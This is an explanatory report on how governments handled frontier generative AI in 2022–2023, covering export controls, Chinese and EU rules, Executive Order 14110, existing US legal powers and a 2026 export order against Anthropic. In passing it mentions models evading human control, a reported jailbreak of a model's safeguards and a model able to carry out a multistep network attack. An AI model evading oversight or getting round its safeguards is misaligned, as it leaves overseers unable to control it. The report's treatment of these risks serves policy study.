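# Evaluating early government responses to frontier generative AI in 2022 and 2023

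## What governments did between October 2022 and December 2023

Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces text, images, code or sound in response to a request. Governments made their first large set of decisions about it between October 2022 and December 2023. The United States restricted chip sales to China, China wrote content rules, Italy suspended a chatbot, and the European Union (EU) reached a deal on a comprehensive AI law. Whether that response was adequate is still disputed, partly because the measures had different targets. Some dealt with the use of AI products and others with the development of the most capable models, and a rule can change what a chatbot shows its users without affecting how the next model is trained.

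Most of the government activity in this period followed the release of ChatGPT by the US company OpenAI on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that learns to write and converse from vast amounts of text. It passed a million users within five days, according to TIME's *The 3 Most Important AI Policy Milestones of 2023* (2023), and *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025) describes its growth as the fastest of any technology product in history. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model that also accepts images. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) placed it in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5, the model behind earlier versions of ChatGPT, had scored in the bottom 10%. GPT-4 still tended to "hallucinate", or invent facts, as Guzman (2023) noted in *OpenAI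 releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*. Officials could not learn from the technical report how large the model was, what hardware it used or how much computation went into it, because OpenAI withheld these details, citing competition and safety.

European officials had some reason to think they were ahead on AI regulation. According to a December 2023 account in Deccan Herald, they consulted thousands of experts over three years before publishing a 125-page draft AI Act in April 2021. They had chosen to regulate uses of AI, such as hiring, school admissions and policing, and mostly to leave the underlying models alone. This approach was hard to apply to a chatbot, which has no fixed use. The draft did not mention the kind of AI that powers ChatGPT. The EU's member governments had just agreed to cover such models when ChatGPT appeared, but its release reopened the argument about how to do so.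 In Washington, lawmakers had paid little attention to AI before then. Jack Clark, a founder of the AI company Anthropic, had been giving tutorials to Congress for years, usually to a handful of aides, but after ChatGPT's release lawmakers filled the room.

Much of the later debate concerns the models behind such products. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and companies can build them into many products. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023, but models lose that label as better ones appear. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a convenient measure for regulation because a developer can estimate it before the model exists and because it correlates fairly well with ability. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error with high accuracy by fitting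 a curve of the form L(C) = aC^b + c to a series of smaller models, where C is training compute, L is the model's prediction error, and a, b and c are constants. The smaller models were trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. However, all the models in the series shared one training method, and OpenAI said that some abilities remained hard to predict.

### The main measures by date

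| Date | Measure | Binding? | Whom it bound | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | US export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Yes | Sellers of the listed items, including some foreign-made ones; US persons helping advanced chip plants in China | In stages, on 7, 12 and 21 October 2022 |
| 25 November 2022 | China's deep synthesis provisions | Yes | Providers of content-generating services, their technical suppliers, their users, and app stores | 10 January 2023 |
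| 29 March 2023 | UK white paper on AI regulation, after a budget promise of a taskforce on foundation models | No | No one | No legal effect |
| 30 March 2023 | Italy's order against ChatGPT | Yes | OpenAI | When OpenAI received it; ChatGPT returned in late April 2023 |
| May 2023 | US Senate hearing with OpenAI's chief executive | No | No one | No legal effect |
| 10 July 2023 | China's interim measures on generative AI | Yes | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | 15 August 2023 |
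| July 2023 | Voluntary commitments to the White House | No | The companies that made them, by promise only | On announcement |
| Summer 2023 | US Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI | An investigation; no new rule | OpenAI, as its subject | On opening |
| October 2023 | G7 code of conduct | No | Developers that chose to follow it | On publication |
| 30 October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | Yes | Federal agencies and, through them, developers of very large models and owners of very large computing clusters | On signature for agencies; company reporting due to begin by 28 January 2024 |
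| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit and declaration | No | 28 countries and the EU, politically | On agreement |
| 8 December 2023 | Deal on the EU AI Act | Not yet | No one in 2023; later, companies that supply or deploy AI in the EU | Not in 2023; negotiators expected a delay of up to two years after passage |

### Measures with legal force

The two earliest measures were not responses to ChatGPT. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the chip controls almost eight weeks before the chatbot came out. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) referred to Chinese supercomputers, weapons and surveillance. Sellers now needed a licence to send certain high-performance chips to China, and to send equipment to plants there that made advanced semiconductors. The bureau would presume refusal for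 Chinese-owned plants and decide case by case for those owned by multinational companies. The controls are included here because frontier models depend on chips of this kind. The Commerce Department tightened them with a second set of rules on 17 October 2023, which took effect a month later and extended licence requirements for advanced chips to dozens of other countries. Both sets restricted the means of training such models abroad but did not limit what companies could train inside the United States.

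The Chinese government issued its *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) five days before ChatGPT's release. "Deep synthesis" is the official term for using algorithms to make or alter text, sound, images and video, and the rules were aimed at deepfakes (faked recordings of real people) as well as text. Providers must verify users' real identities, review users' inputs and the resulting outputs, and label content that could mislead the public. Services that could sway public opinion must also file with the authorities.

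Rules specifically for generative AI followed seven months later. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) held providers responsible for content as its producers. Providers had to use lawfully sourced training data and keep output in line with "Core Socialist Values". If they found illegal content, they had to stop it, correct the model and report the matter. Guarini Global's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* calls this China's first binding regulation on generative AI. That slightly overstates its novelty, since the provisions in force from January already covered "smart dialogue" and automated writing. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) explains that an earlier draft would have covered every use of the technology, including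 research. The final text applied only to services open to the mainland public, so a Chinese laboratory could develop a model for research or internal use without coming under these rules.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, went after one product. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list four findings against OpenAI under EU privacy law:

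- it gave people no notice that it was collecting their data;
- it had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its algorithms;
- ChatGPT produced inaccurate information about people;
- nothing checked the age of users, although OpenAI's own terms set a minimum of 13.

The Garante had opened its investigation on its own initiative, after wide press coverage and a recent breach that exposed users' data and chat queries. It ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked access from the country in response. On 12 April the authority published its terms for lifting the order. Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) gave OpenAI until 30 April to publish a privacy notice, ask users' ages, and let people object to the use of their data or have errors about them corrected. ChatGPT returned to Italy before the deadline, with changes that DW reported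 at the time. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation that summer into how OpenAI handled user data.

The EU's deal of 8 December 2023 went much further on paper. In the tiers Christodorescu and colleagues describe, negotiators kept the original bans on some uses and strict duties for high-risk ones, and added rules for general-purpose models. All providers of these models would have to publish information about their training data and energy consumption. Models that posed "systemic risks", as determined by their compute, number of parameters and number of business users, would carry further duties of evaluation, risk management and cybersecurity. The maximum fine was 7% of global revenue. France, Germany and Italy had tried in November to lighten the rules for general-purpose models, and TIME judged that the supporters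 of stricter regulation had won. But at the end of 2023 the deal was a political agreement that still needed technical drafting, and it did not yet bind any company.

### Promises, hearings and a summit

Britain initially chose not to legislate. Its policy white paper of 29 March 2023 ruled out both a new AI law and a new regulator (Inside Global Tech, *UK Government Adopts a Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation*, 2023). Donelan, the minister in charge, gave the speed of change as her reason. In *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper* (2023), she pointed to the sudden public awareness of generative AI and argued that a non-statutory framework would let the government learn, adjust and step in later if necessary. Critics cited the speed of change as a reason to act quickly instead. The taskforce the government had promised in that spring's budget, led by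 the former technology investor Ian Hogarth, grew into the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body for developing ways to test the most powerful models.

The US Congress passed no AI legislation in this period. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified in May 2023, and by October federal legislators had held more than a dozen hearings on AI and introduced more than 50 bills, by Christodorescu and colleagues' count. The White House instead asked the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, after a meeting in May, to draft safety rules for their own companies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later recalled that the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had returned his company's suggestions and told it to promise more. The voluntary commitments followed in July and included testing by outside parties, which most of the four companies were already doing. Companies faced no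 legal penalty for breaking the commitments.

The G7 took a similar approach in October 2023 with its code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code lists eleven actions, to be applied in proportion to the risk, including testing for dangerous capabilities such as "self-replication", reporting publicly on what a system can and cannot do, and securing it against theft and attack. Christodorescu and colleagues consider the code unusually specific about who should do what, compared with earlier statements of AI principles. Anthropic said publicly that the code would inform its practices.

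A few days later, on 1 November, the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Nigeria, and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. Much of its text repeats themes from older international agreements, such as fairness, privacy and human oversight, but its attention to "frontier" AI is new. The signatories recognised that people might misuse such systems, for instance to mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and that developers might fail to understand or control them. They placed the main responsibility for safety on the developers. They also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, support an international network of research on frontier safety, and develop national policies proportionate to those risks. The declaration does not limit any model or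 set a timetable for rules.

The British hosts also obtained descriptions of the leading companies' safety policies. Researchers who compared these with the good practice the UK had published beforehand found that many fell short. For example, none of the companies let safety testers examine its training data. The countries agreed to meet again in South Korea in May 2024 and then in France. Opinions of the event varied. The Deccan Herald's account was that it had "produced a deal to keep talking", while Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called it a "major diplomatic achievement".

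### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave more than 50 federal bodies over 100 tasks, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). Many of the tasks were to write guidance or reports, on subjects from visas for AI specialists to civil rights, the labelling of AI-generated content and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The heaviest obligation on AI developers was a reporting duty. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, such as by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). The companies would have to disclose their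 training plans, who held the model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters and their location. The department also had to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

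A company above the 10^26-operation threshold had to give the government information, but it did not need permission to train or release the model, so the requirement fell short of licensing. Harris and Jaikaran cite estimates that the threshold exceeded the compute used to train any model up to then, with GPT-4 just under it. A cluster at the order's reporting limit would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations at full theoretical capacity. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of that capacity.

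### Two standards of judgement

Whether any of these decisions was good depends partly on the standard. The fair way to judge officials is by what they knew, or could have found out, when they made the decision, since they cannot be blamed for facts that nobody had. For anyone deciding whether to copy a decision, its results are the more useful test. But a measure does not cause everything that follows it. Identifying its effects requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened had the government chosen differently. Nobody can observe that directly, so it has to come from comparison or argument.

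Biden's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, set in October 2023 just above the compute used to train GPT-4, was a reasonable choice because it would cover a larger next generation of models and exempt existing ones. But OpenAI had measured the link between compute and ability for a fixed training method. If developers later found methods that got more ability out of fewer operations, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and its developer would not have to report it. The threshold would then have failed even though officials had chosen well on the evidence they had. How badly it had failed would depend on which models a lower threshold would have covered, and whether their developers would have shared the same test results with the government anyway.

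## Legal powers governments already had

Governments had considerable legal power over AI companies before any of them wrote a law about generative AI. President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require AI developers to report to the federal government, and Italy acted against ChatGPT under general privacy law. These older powers matter when judging the response because officials deserve more blame for not using a power they had than for failing to get a new law passed.

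The fullest survey of the American powers is *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum published in July 2024 by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation. It compared existing law with a complete system of oversight, in which the government would track and license both AI hardware and the training of frontier models, and license the models' release. LawAI concluded that existing powers could not supply such a system and that a robust one would almost certainly need new legislation from Congress. Several existing powers could still provide part of it. The memorandum ranks eleven groups of powers by likely usefulness, deliberately including some that are unlikely to succeed. It does not estimate how likely any of them would be to survive a lawsuit, because that would depend on exactly how the government used them.

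### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct parts of private industry in the interests of "national defense", a term that Congress has widened several times. It was the legal basis for the reporting duty that Executive Order 14110 placed on developers of very large models. The order did not name a specific provision of the Act, but LawAI infers from the order's wording and later Commerce Department statements that it relied mainly on section 705, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise".

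Commerce had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994, so a duty to report on an "ongoing basis" was unusual. Critics of the order objected that the act is about production, not restriction, and that AI was no national emergency. LawAI considers these arguments legally dubious, but notes that President George H. W. Bush complained in 1992 that using the section to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans". In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) are more sceptical, and read this part of the act as a set of administrative provisions useful for finding weak points in supply chains. However, they were asking whether a president could force companies to submit models for vetting, which is a bigger demand than a report. Nobody had sued over the reporting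 duty by the time LawAI wrote, and President Trump rescinded the order in 2025.

Even on a generous reading, section 705 covers only information, so officials could not have used it to stop a model's release.

Section 708 addresses antitrust law, which competing companies may break if they agree to share information or slow down together. Fear of antitrust enforcement was one reason the laboratories gave each other so little safety information. If the president approves a "voluntary agreement" for national defence, the companies gain a defence against civil and criminal antitrust suits for what they do under it. LawAI suggests that AI developers could have used such an agreement to exchange findings about dangerous capabilities, adopt common safety standards, or set an agreed pace for larger training runs. The Biden administration obtained its voluntary commitments in 2023 without using this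 power. The obvious weakness is that any company could have refused to join, but because the power compelled nobody, it was probably the easiest of the unused American powers to defend in court.

Title I of the act is far more forceful. Its "priorities" power lets the government require a company to fill government contracts before those of other customers, and its "allocations" power lets the president distribute "materials, services, and facilities" as needed for national defence. In theory, the Commerce Department could have allocated scarce AI chips only to companies that met its safety requirements, or ordered other companies to put different work ahead of frontier models. Either measure would have amounted to a partial licensing requirement for training in the United States.

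No administration has used the allocations power since the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic the government used the priorities power to speed up production of masks and ventilators. Those orders were meant to increase production, and an order to withhold chips would have had the opposite aim. LawAI thought such an order unlikely, and a court would have had good reason to question it. The act also has an expiry date, so a permanent system built on it would have needed Congress to keep renewing it. It was in force throughout 2022 and 2023, but most of its powers lapsed on 30 September 2025, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, before Congress renewed them.

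### Export controls and emergency powers

Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which civilian goods, software and technology with military uses need a licence to leave the United States. Its control list has more than 3,000 entries. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in California can also count as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export".

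The bureau can also act without changing the list, by sending a company an "is informed" letter saying that a particular transaction now needs a licence because of the risk of a prohibited use. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, received one on 26 August 2022 covering sales of certain chips to China and Russia, a few weeks before the October 2022 chip rules. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes such letters as fairly routine in the chip trade and often a precursor to public rules.

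The bureau did not use these regulations against AI models in 2022 or 2023, apart from an existing entry for a narrow kind of software that analyses geographical images. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of the weights of models trained above a compute threshold. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls the restrictions on weights the first of their kind and notes that the rule exempted models whose weights were already public. The government never enforced the rule, but the Biden administration wrote it without new legislation, which suggests that it could also have controlled exports of unpublished weights in 2023. Such a control would not have applied to a company that trained a model in the United States and kept the weights there.

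The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) also covers foreign dealings. Once the president declares an emergency that arises largely abroad, the act allows the government to "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions involving a foreign country or national. Executive Order 14110 used the act to support a planned requirement that cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models, relying on an emergency declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. The bureau did not propose the rule until 29 January 2024, so no cloud company had to report under it in 2023.

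LawAI suggests that IEEPA could have supported more, such as requiring a safety evaluation before an American laboratory sold subscriptions abroad. But the act exempts "information" and "informational materials", and lawyers disagree about whether model weights fall under that exemption. Ball and Frazier quickly dismiss the act as a basis for reviewing American companies' models, and they are probably right when the customers are also American.

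### Contracts, consumer protection and some long shots

The US government is a large customer, and the president can set conditions for its contracts if they have a "reasonably close nexus" to economical and efficient purchasing. Courts apply this test leniently. An amendment to federal purchasing rules could have barred contractors from releasing an advanced model before a specified safety review. Executive Order 14110 used funding conditions more narrowly, requiring recipients of federal research money to follow the framework for screening synthetic DNA orders that the White House published in April 2024. A company can avoid such conditions by turning down federal money. The government could have made this harder by forbidding contractors to deal with companies that did not comply, and LawAI thinks even this would probably hold up in court. The president's authority over grants is less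 certain than over contracts, because the Constitution gives the spending power to Congress.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had a more flexible power. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The commission had already used Section 5 to develop data security rules through lawsuits, most of which ended in settlements requiring better practices and outside audits. In several cases it made companies delete models they had developed with illegally collected data. LawAI saw these settlements as a possible template for regulating AI safety one company at a time.

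In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission stayed closer to its usual work. It opened an inquiry into OpenAI, and in August it sued a company called Automators for deceiving customers about what its AI tools could do. It could also have demanded confidential information from all the leading developers under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which requires no suspicion of wrongdoing. It could plausibly have learned about training runs this way months before the October executive order. The commission would have found it much harder to use consumer law to stop a model on the ground that it might help someone make a weapon.

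Some of the remaining ideas required stretching existing law. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 allows the president to shut down certain electronic devices in an emergency, and a bold reading might include data centres, but no president has used it. The Atomic Energy Act restricts data about the design of nuclear weapons, so the Energy Department could in theory require permits for models able to produce such data. The government could also have sued a developer under the laws against biological and chemical weapons, but it would have had to persuade a judge that releasing a general-purpose model amounts to "knowingly" assisting a weapons maker.

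### Europe, Britain and China

European data protection authorities had stronger powers over foreign chatbots than most American agencies had over domestic ones. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, they can restrict or ban a company's processing of personal data and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. OpenAI had no European establishment in early 2023, so each national authority could act on its own, as Italy's did, instead of leaving the case to a lead regulator in another country.

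The regulation also applies to training, at least where the training data include information about people in Europe. In principle, this made it one of the few existing laws that could affect how companies developed models as well as how they offered them. But in 2023 it was uncertain whether a developer could lawfully collect personal data from the public web on the basis of its own "legitimate interests". The European authorities jointly accepted in December 2024 that it could in some circumstances. Because the law protects only personal data, a model trained without any could help someone attack a power grid without raising an issue under it.

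Britain's existing regulators could act within their own fields. The Information Commissioner's Office has data protection powers similar to those of EU regulators, and in October 2023 it issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap over the privacy risks of Snapchat's chatbot. The Competition and Markets Authority opened a review of the market for foundation models in May 2023. Ministers could also block foreign takeovers of British AI companies on security grounds under a 2021 act. None of them was responsible for deciding whether a model was safe enough to train or release, and the government's taskforce had no statutory power to demand access to models.

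China already had most of the legal powers it needed. Since March 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms able to influence public opinion had had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, and older rules required a security assessment of such services. The interim measures of July 2023 applied both duties to generative AI offered to the public. Formally, the first was only a duty to file, but companies waited for official clearance before opening their chatbots to everyone, so it worked much like a licence for release. Chinese companies were unlikely to defeat the regulator in court. The main gap was the exemption for models kept for research or internal use.

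### Money, staff and computing power

Governments need much less legal authority to spend money than to restrain a company, although they do need a budget. Title III of the Defense Production Act permits subsidies, loans and purchase commitments for industries important to defence. Biden used it in March 2023 to support domestic production of circuit boards and advanced packaging of chips. The government could have attached safety or reporting conditions to such contracts.

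The same act gives agency heads two little-known hiring powers. The first lets them recruit outside the competitive civil service and pay higher salaries, and the second lets them train a reserve of outside executives for emergencies. LawAI considers the reserve something of a failure since the Cold War, and no units are active. Agencies needed people who understood developers' reports to run a reporting system, and even more so to run a licensing system. Better use of these powers could have helped them find those people, though it would not have constrained any developer directly.

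Public computing capacity would have let academics and government scientists study large models without depending on the companies that made them. In January 2023, a US government task force proposed a National AI Research Resource costing $2.6 billion over six years. Congress did not provide that sum, and Executive Order 14110 called for only a pilot, which opened in January 2024. Britain promised about £900 million for a new supercomputer and AI research computing in its March 2023 budget, and then £100 million for the foundation model taskforce. These measures used state power over AI development to expand what the public sector could do, but they did not change the private laboratories' plans.

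### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In 2022 and 2023, no government tried to use export law to take a frontier model away from its users. The US government did in June 2026, and that case is the best available evidence of what the same law might have achieved earlier.

On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter about its two newest models. The company had released Claude Fable 5 widely that week, and only selected customers could use Mythos 5, a more advanced version. The letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or providing it to any "foreign person" anywhere. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality,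 so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Commerce let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). Access began to return on 1 July.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies:

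- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the bureau require a licence for any item subject to the regulations, if there is an unacceptable risk of its diversion to military-intelligence uses or users in countries such as China and Russia.

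Both provisions were already in force in 2023, and neither required a new entry on the control list. The list had no entry for model weights at the time, but that would not have stopped the department from sending a similar letter about GPT-4.

It is unclear whether the letter was lawful. A provision about military intelligence in particular countries is a strange basis for excluding a Canadian lawyer, and Mayer Brown calls the worldwide scope unprecedented. In the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act. The head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

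The hardest legal issue is whether using a hosted model, one that runs on its developer's servers, involves an export. A customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the weights or source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

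There are two ways to argue the government's side. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether access amounts to release because of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rules on deemed exports exclude compiled software, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) raises a better argument, that some of the answers are themselves controlled technology. If a model writes out information necessary to develop a controlled hacking tool, the model's developer has arguably exported that information to whoever asked. This would justify controlling dangerous answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if the developer's filters did not work. The Commerce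 letter named the models but did not specify which controlled items their answers would help to develop.

In 2023, the exemption for published material made export law better suited to restraining developers that kept control of their models than those that gave it up. The regulations generally do not apply to software that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Anthropic might have argued that its widely used models qualified, but the argument is weak for closed models, including GPT-4, because the public could use them but not copy them. Meta's Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download from July 2023 after accepting a licence, would probably have been exempt. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that a developer loses control of a model once its weights are public.

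A letter sent before publication would have raised a problem under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In the 1990s, courts held that export rules against publishing encryption software were prior restraints, meaning requirements to get the government's permission before speaking, and struck them down. LawAI thinks model weights are easier to restrict than source code, since they tell a computer what to do and no human can read them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise argue that the amendment probably does not protect weights, but they regard restrictions on open release, or on access through a developer's servers, as a form of prior restraint. In October 2026, Vagle (2026) wrote in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it was still unclear whether weights are speech.

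In 2023, officials would also have had little evidence to cite in a letter declaring GPT-4 an unacceptable military-intelligence risk. Safety tests that OpenAI published that March had found the model no better than existing tools at exploiting software vulnerabilities. The evidence was much stronger by the time of the 2026 order, although the danger was disputed even then. The UK AI Security Institute had found that an earlier Mythos model could carry out, with some reliability, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. The order followed a reported jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, while Anthropic said it exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

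The 2026 case shows that a company may comply with a doubtful order long before a judge examines it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. In 2023 the government could probably have obtained similar compliance for a few weeks. It had firmer authority to require licences for sending closed weights abroad. A ban covering only use from China and Russia would have changed little, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there. None of these orders would have prohibited an American company from training its next model, although requiring licences for foreign engineers who handled the weights could have disrupted the work.

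### The levers compared

| Lever | Status in 2022–2023 | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Used for the October 2023 reporting duty | Obtain information from developers | No power to stop a model |
| Export controls on chips | Used | Restrict foreign access to hardware | No effect on training in the US |
| IEEPA | Used as the basis for a planned cloud reporting rule | Regulate foreign transactions | Exemption for informational materials |
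| FTC Act | Used against misleading claims and to investigate OpenAI | Punish unfair or deceptive practices | Poor fit with security risks |
| Conditions on federal money | Used narrowly, for DNA screening | Set safety terms for recipients | Companies can refuse the money |
| EU data protection law | Used by Italy | Restrict the processing of personal data | Covers only risks to personal data |
| Existing UK regulators | Used within their own fields | Enforce privacy and competition law | No general power over models |
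| China's filing and assessment system | Used | Hold back public services | Does not cover internal models |
| Public money, hiring and computing | Used on a modest scale | Build public expertise and research capacity | Depends on budgets; does not bind companies |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | Available but unused | Protect safety agreements from antitrust suits | Companies must agree |
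| Defense Production Act, Title I allocation | Available on paper but unused | Direct chips to companies that meet conditions | No use since the Cold War; serious legal doubt |
| Export licences for closed weights | Available but unused | Restrict transfers abroad | Published weights are exempt |
| Export order against a hosted model | Unused; authority doubtful | Cut off foreign users, and perhaps everyone | Remote use may not be an export |
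| General US licence to train or release frontier models | Needed new law | Block a dangerous model before training or release | Congress had not authorised it; First Amendment limits |
| Compulsory UK safety tests before release | Needed new law | Give officials access to unreleased models | Parliament had not authorised them |
| EU safety duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks | Needed new law, which the AI Act was to supply | Require evaluation and risk management | Not in force in 2023 |

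## The case that governments did too little

Many critics think governments did too little about AI in 2023, but they have different dangers in mind. Some worry most about severe risks from frontier models, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. They wanted a law requiring developers of these models to meet a safety standard. Others stress harms that people already suffer, including discrimination, lost work, the use of copyrighted material without permission, and the market power of a few large companies. Both groups believe officials settled for promises when they could have passed laws. They disagree about what those laws should have said, and many in the second group blame talk of extinction for the failure to pass them.

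### A request for licensing

The best evidence for the severe-risk critics is a hearing of 16 May 2023, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Sam Altman told senators that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a certain level of ability. He said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, wanted independent scientists to examine models before release, much as clinical trials test drugs. He also proposed a cabinet-level agency and an international one. Altman supported the idea of an international agency and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. Senator Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with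 us to regulate them".

Critics argue that governments wasted a rare agreement on the need to act. The industry's best-known executive and one of its best-known opponents both asked for binding rules, and senators from both parties said they wanted to act. The Center for AI Policy's *The Cost of Congressional Inaction on AI Legislation* (2025) describes two years of bipartisan effort that ended with no binding duty on companies to guard against catastrophe. Executive Order 14110 required only reports, and Britain had no equivalent requirement. Matt Clifford, an adviser to the British prime minister, said that even the creators of these systems did not know what the systems would be able to do, yet his government relied on the companies' cooperation.

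Efforts to write international rules also made little progress. At a meeting in May 2023, Margrethe Vestager, the EU's head of digital policy, promised a shared US-European code of conduct "within weeks", according to a New York Times assessment that the Deccan Herald carried that December. At the same meeting, the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, criticised Europe for pursuing AI rules that could harm American companies. Months later, there was still no joint code.

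Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argued in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* in early 2026 that a delay of a year or two matters because some protections take years to build. He wrote that there were too few qualified auditors to examine hundreds of AI companies thoroughly, so they would have to concentrate on the top few dozen at most. If the law had created demand for audits sooner, more people would have learned to do them. He made similar points about preparing vaccines and repairing widely used software before attackers exploit its flaws.

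However, the lost year in this account is 2025. In late 2024 Brundage was still calling for comprehensive US regulation by the end of 2025, which implies that a good outcome was still possible despite the inaction of 2023. The point about slow-growing institutions applies to the earlier period too, but it does not make 2023 the decisive missed chance.

The critics felt vindicated in September 2026, when Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI again called for more government oversight. Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that President Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy". Max Stier, who runs the nonpartisan Partnership for Public Service, warned that "Delay is going to prove very costly." TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reported that month that the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights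 had called for an AI bill and an independent regulator, a move OpenAI supported. These appeals show that the legal gap lasted for more than three years, but they do not show whether a licence would have made the models safer.

### Harms that were already happening

In a 2025 retrospective on 2023, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, argued that concern about existential risk often overshadowed the material harms of corporate control over AI and drew attention away from new rules and the enforcement of old ones. It said the resulting safety work also brought governments closer to the companies they might have regulated, because most of that work was voluntary and led by industry. The institute pointed to Vice President Kamala Harris's speech in London during the Bletchley summit, in which she called the existential threats profound but said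 that AI was already causing harm that felt existential to many people.

The privacy group EPIC (2023) had made a similar demand in July, when the White House announced the companies' voluntary commitments. EPIC agreed with the administration that the commitments were "not enough" and asked Congress and regulators for enforceable rules on fairness, transparency, privacy and civil rights.

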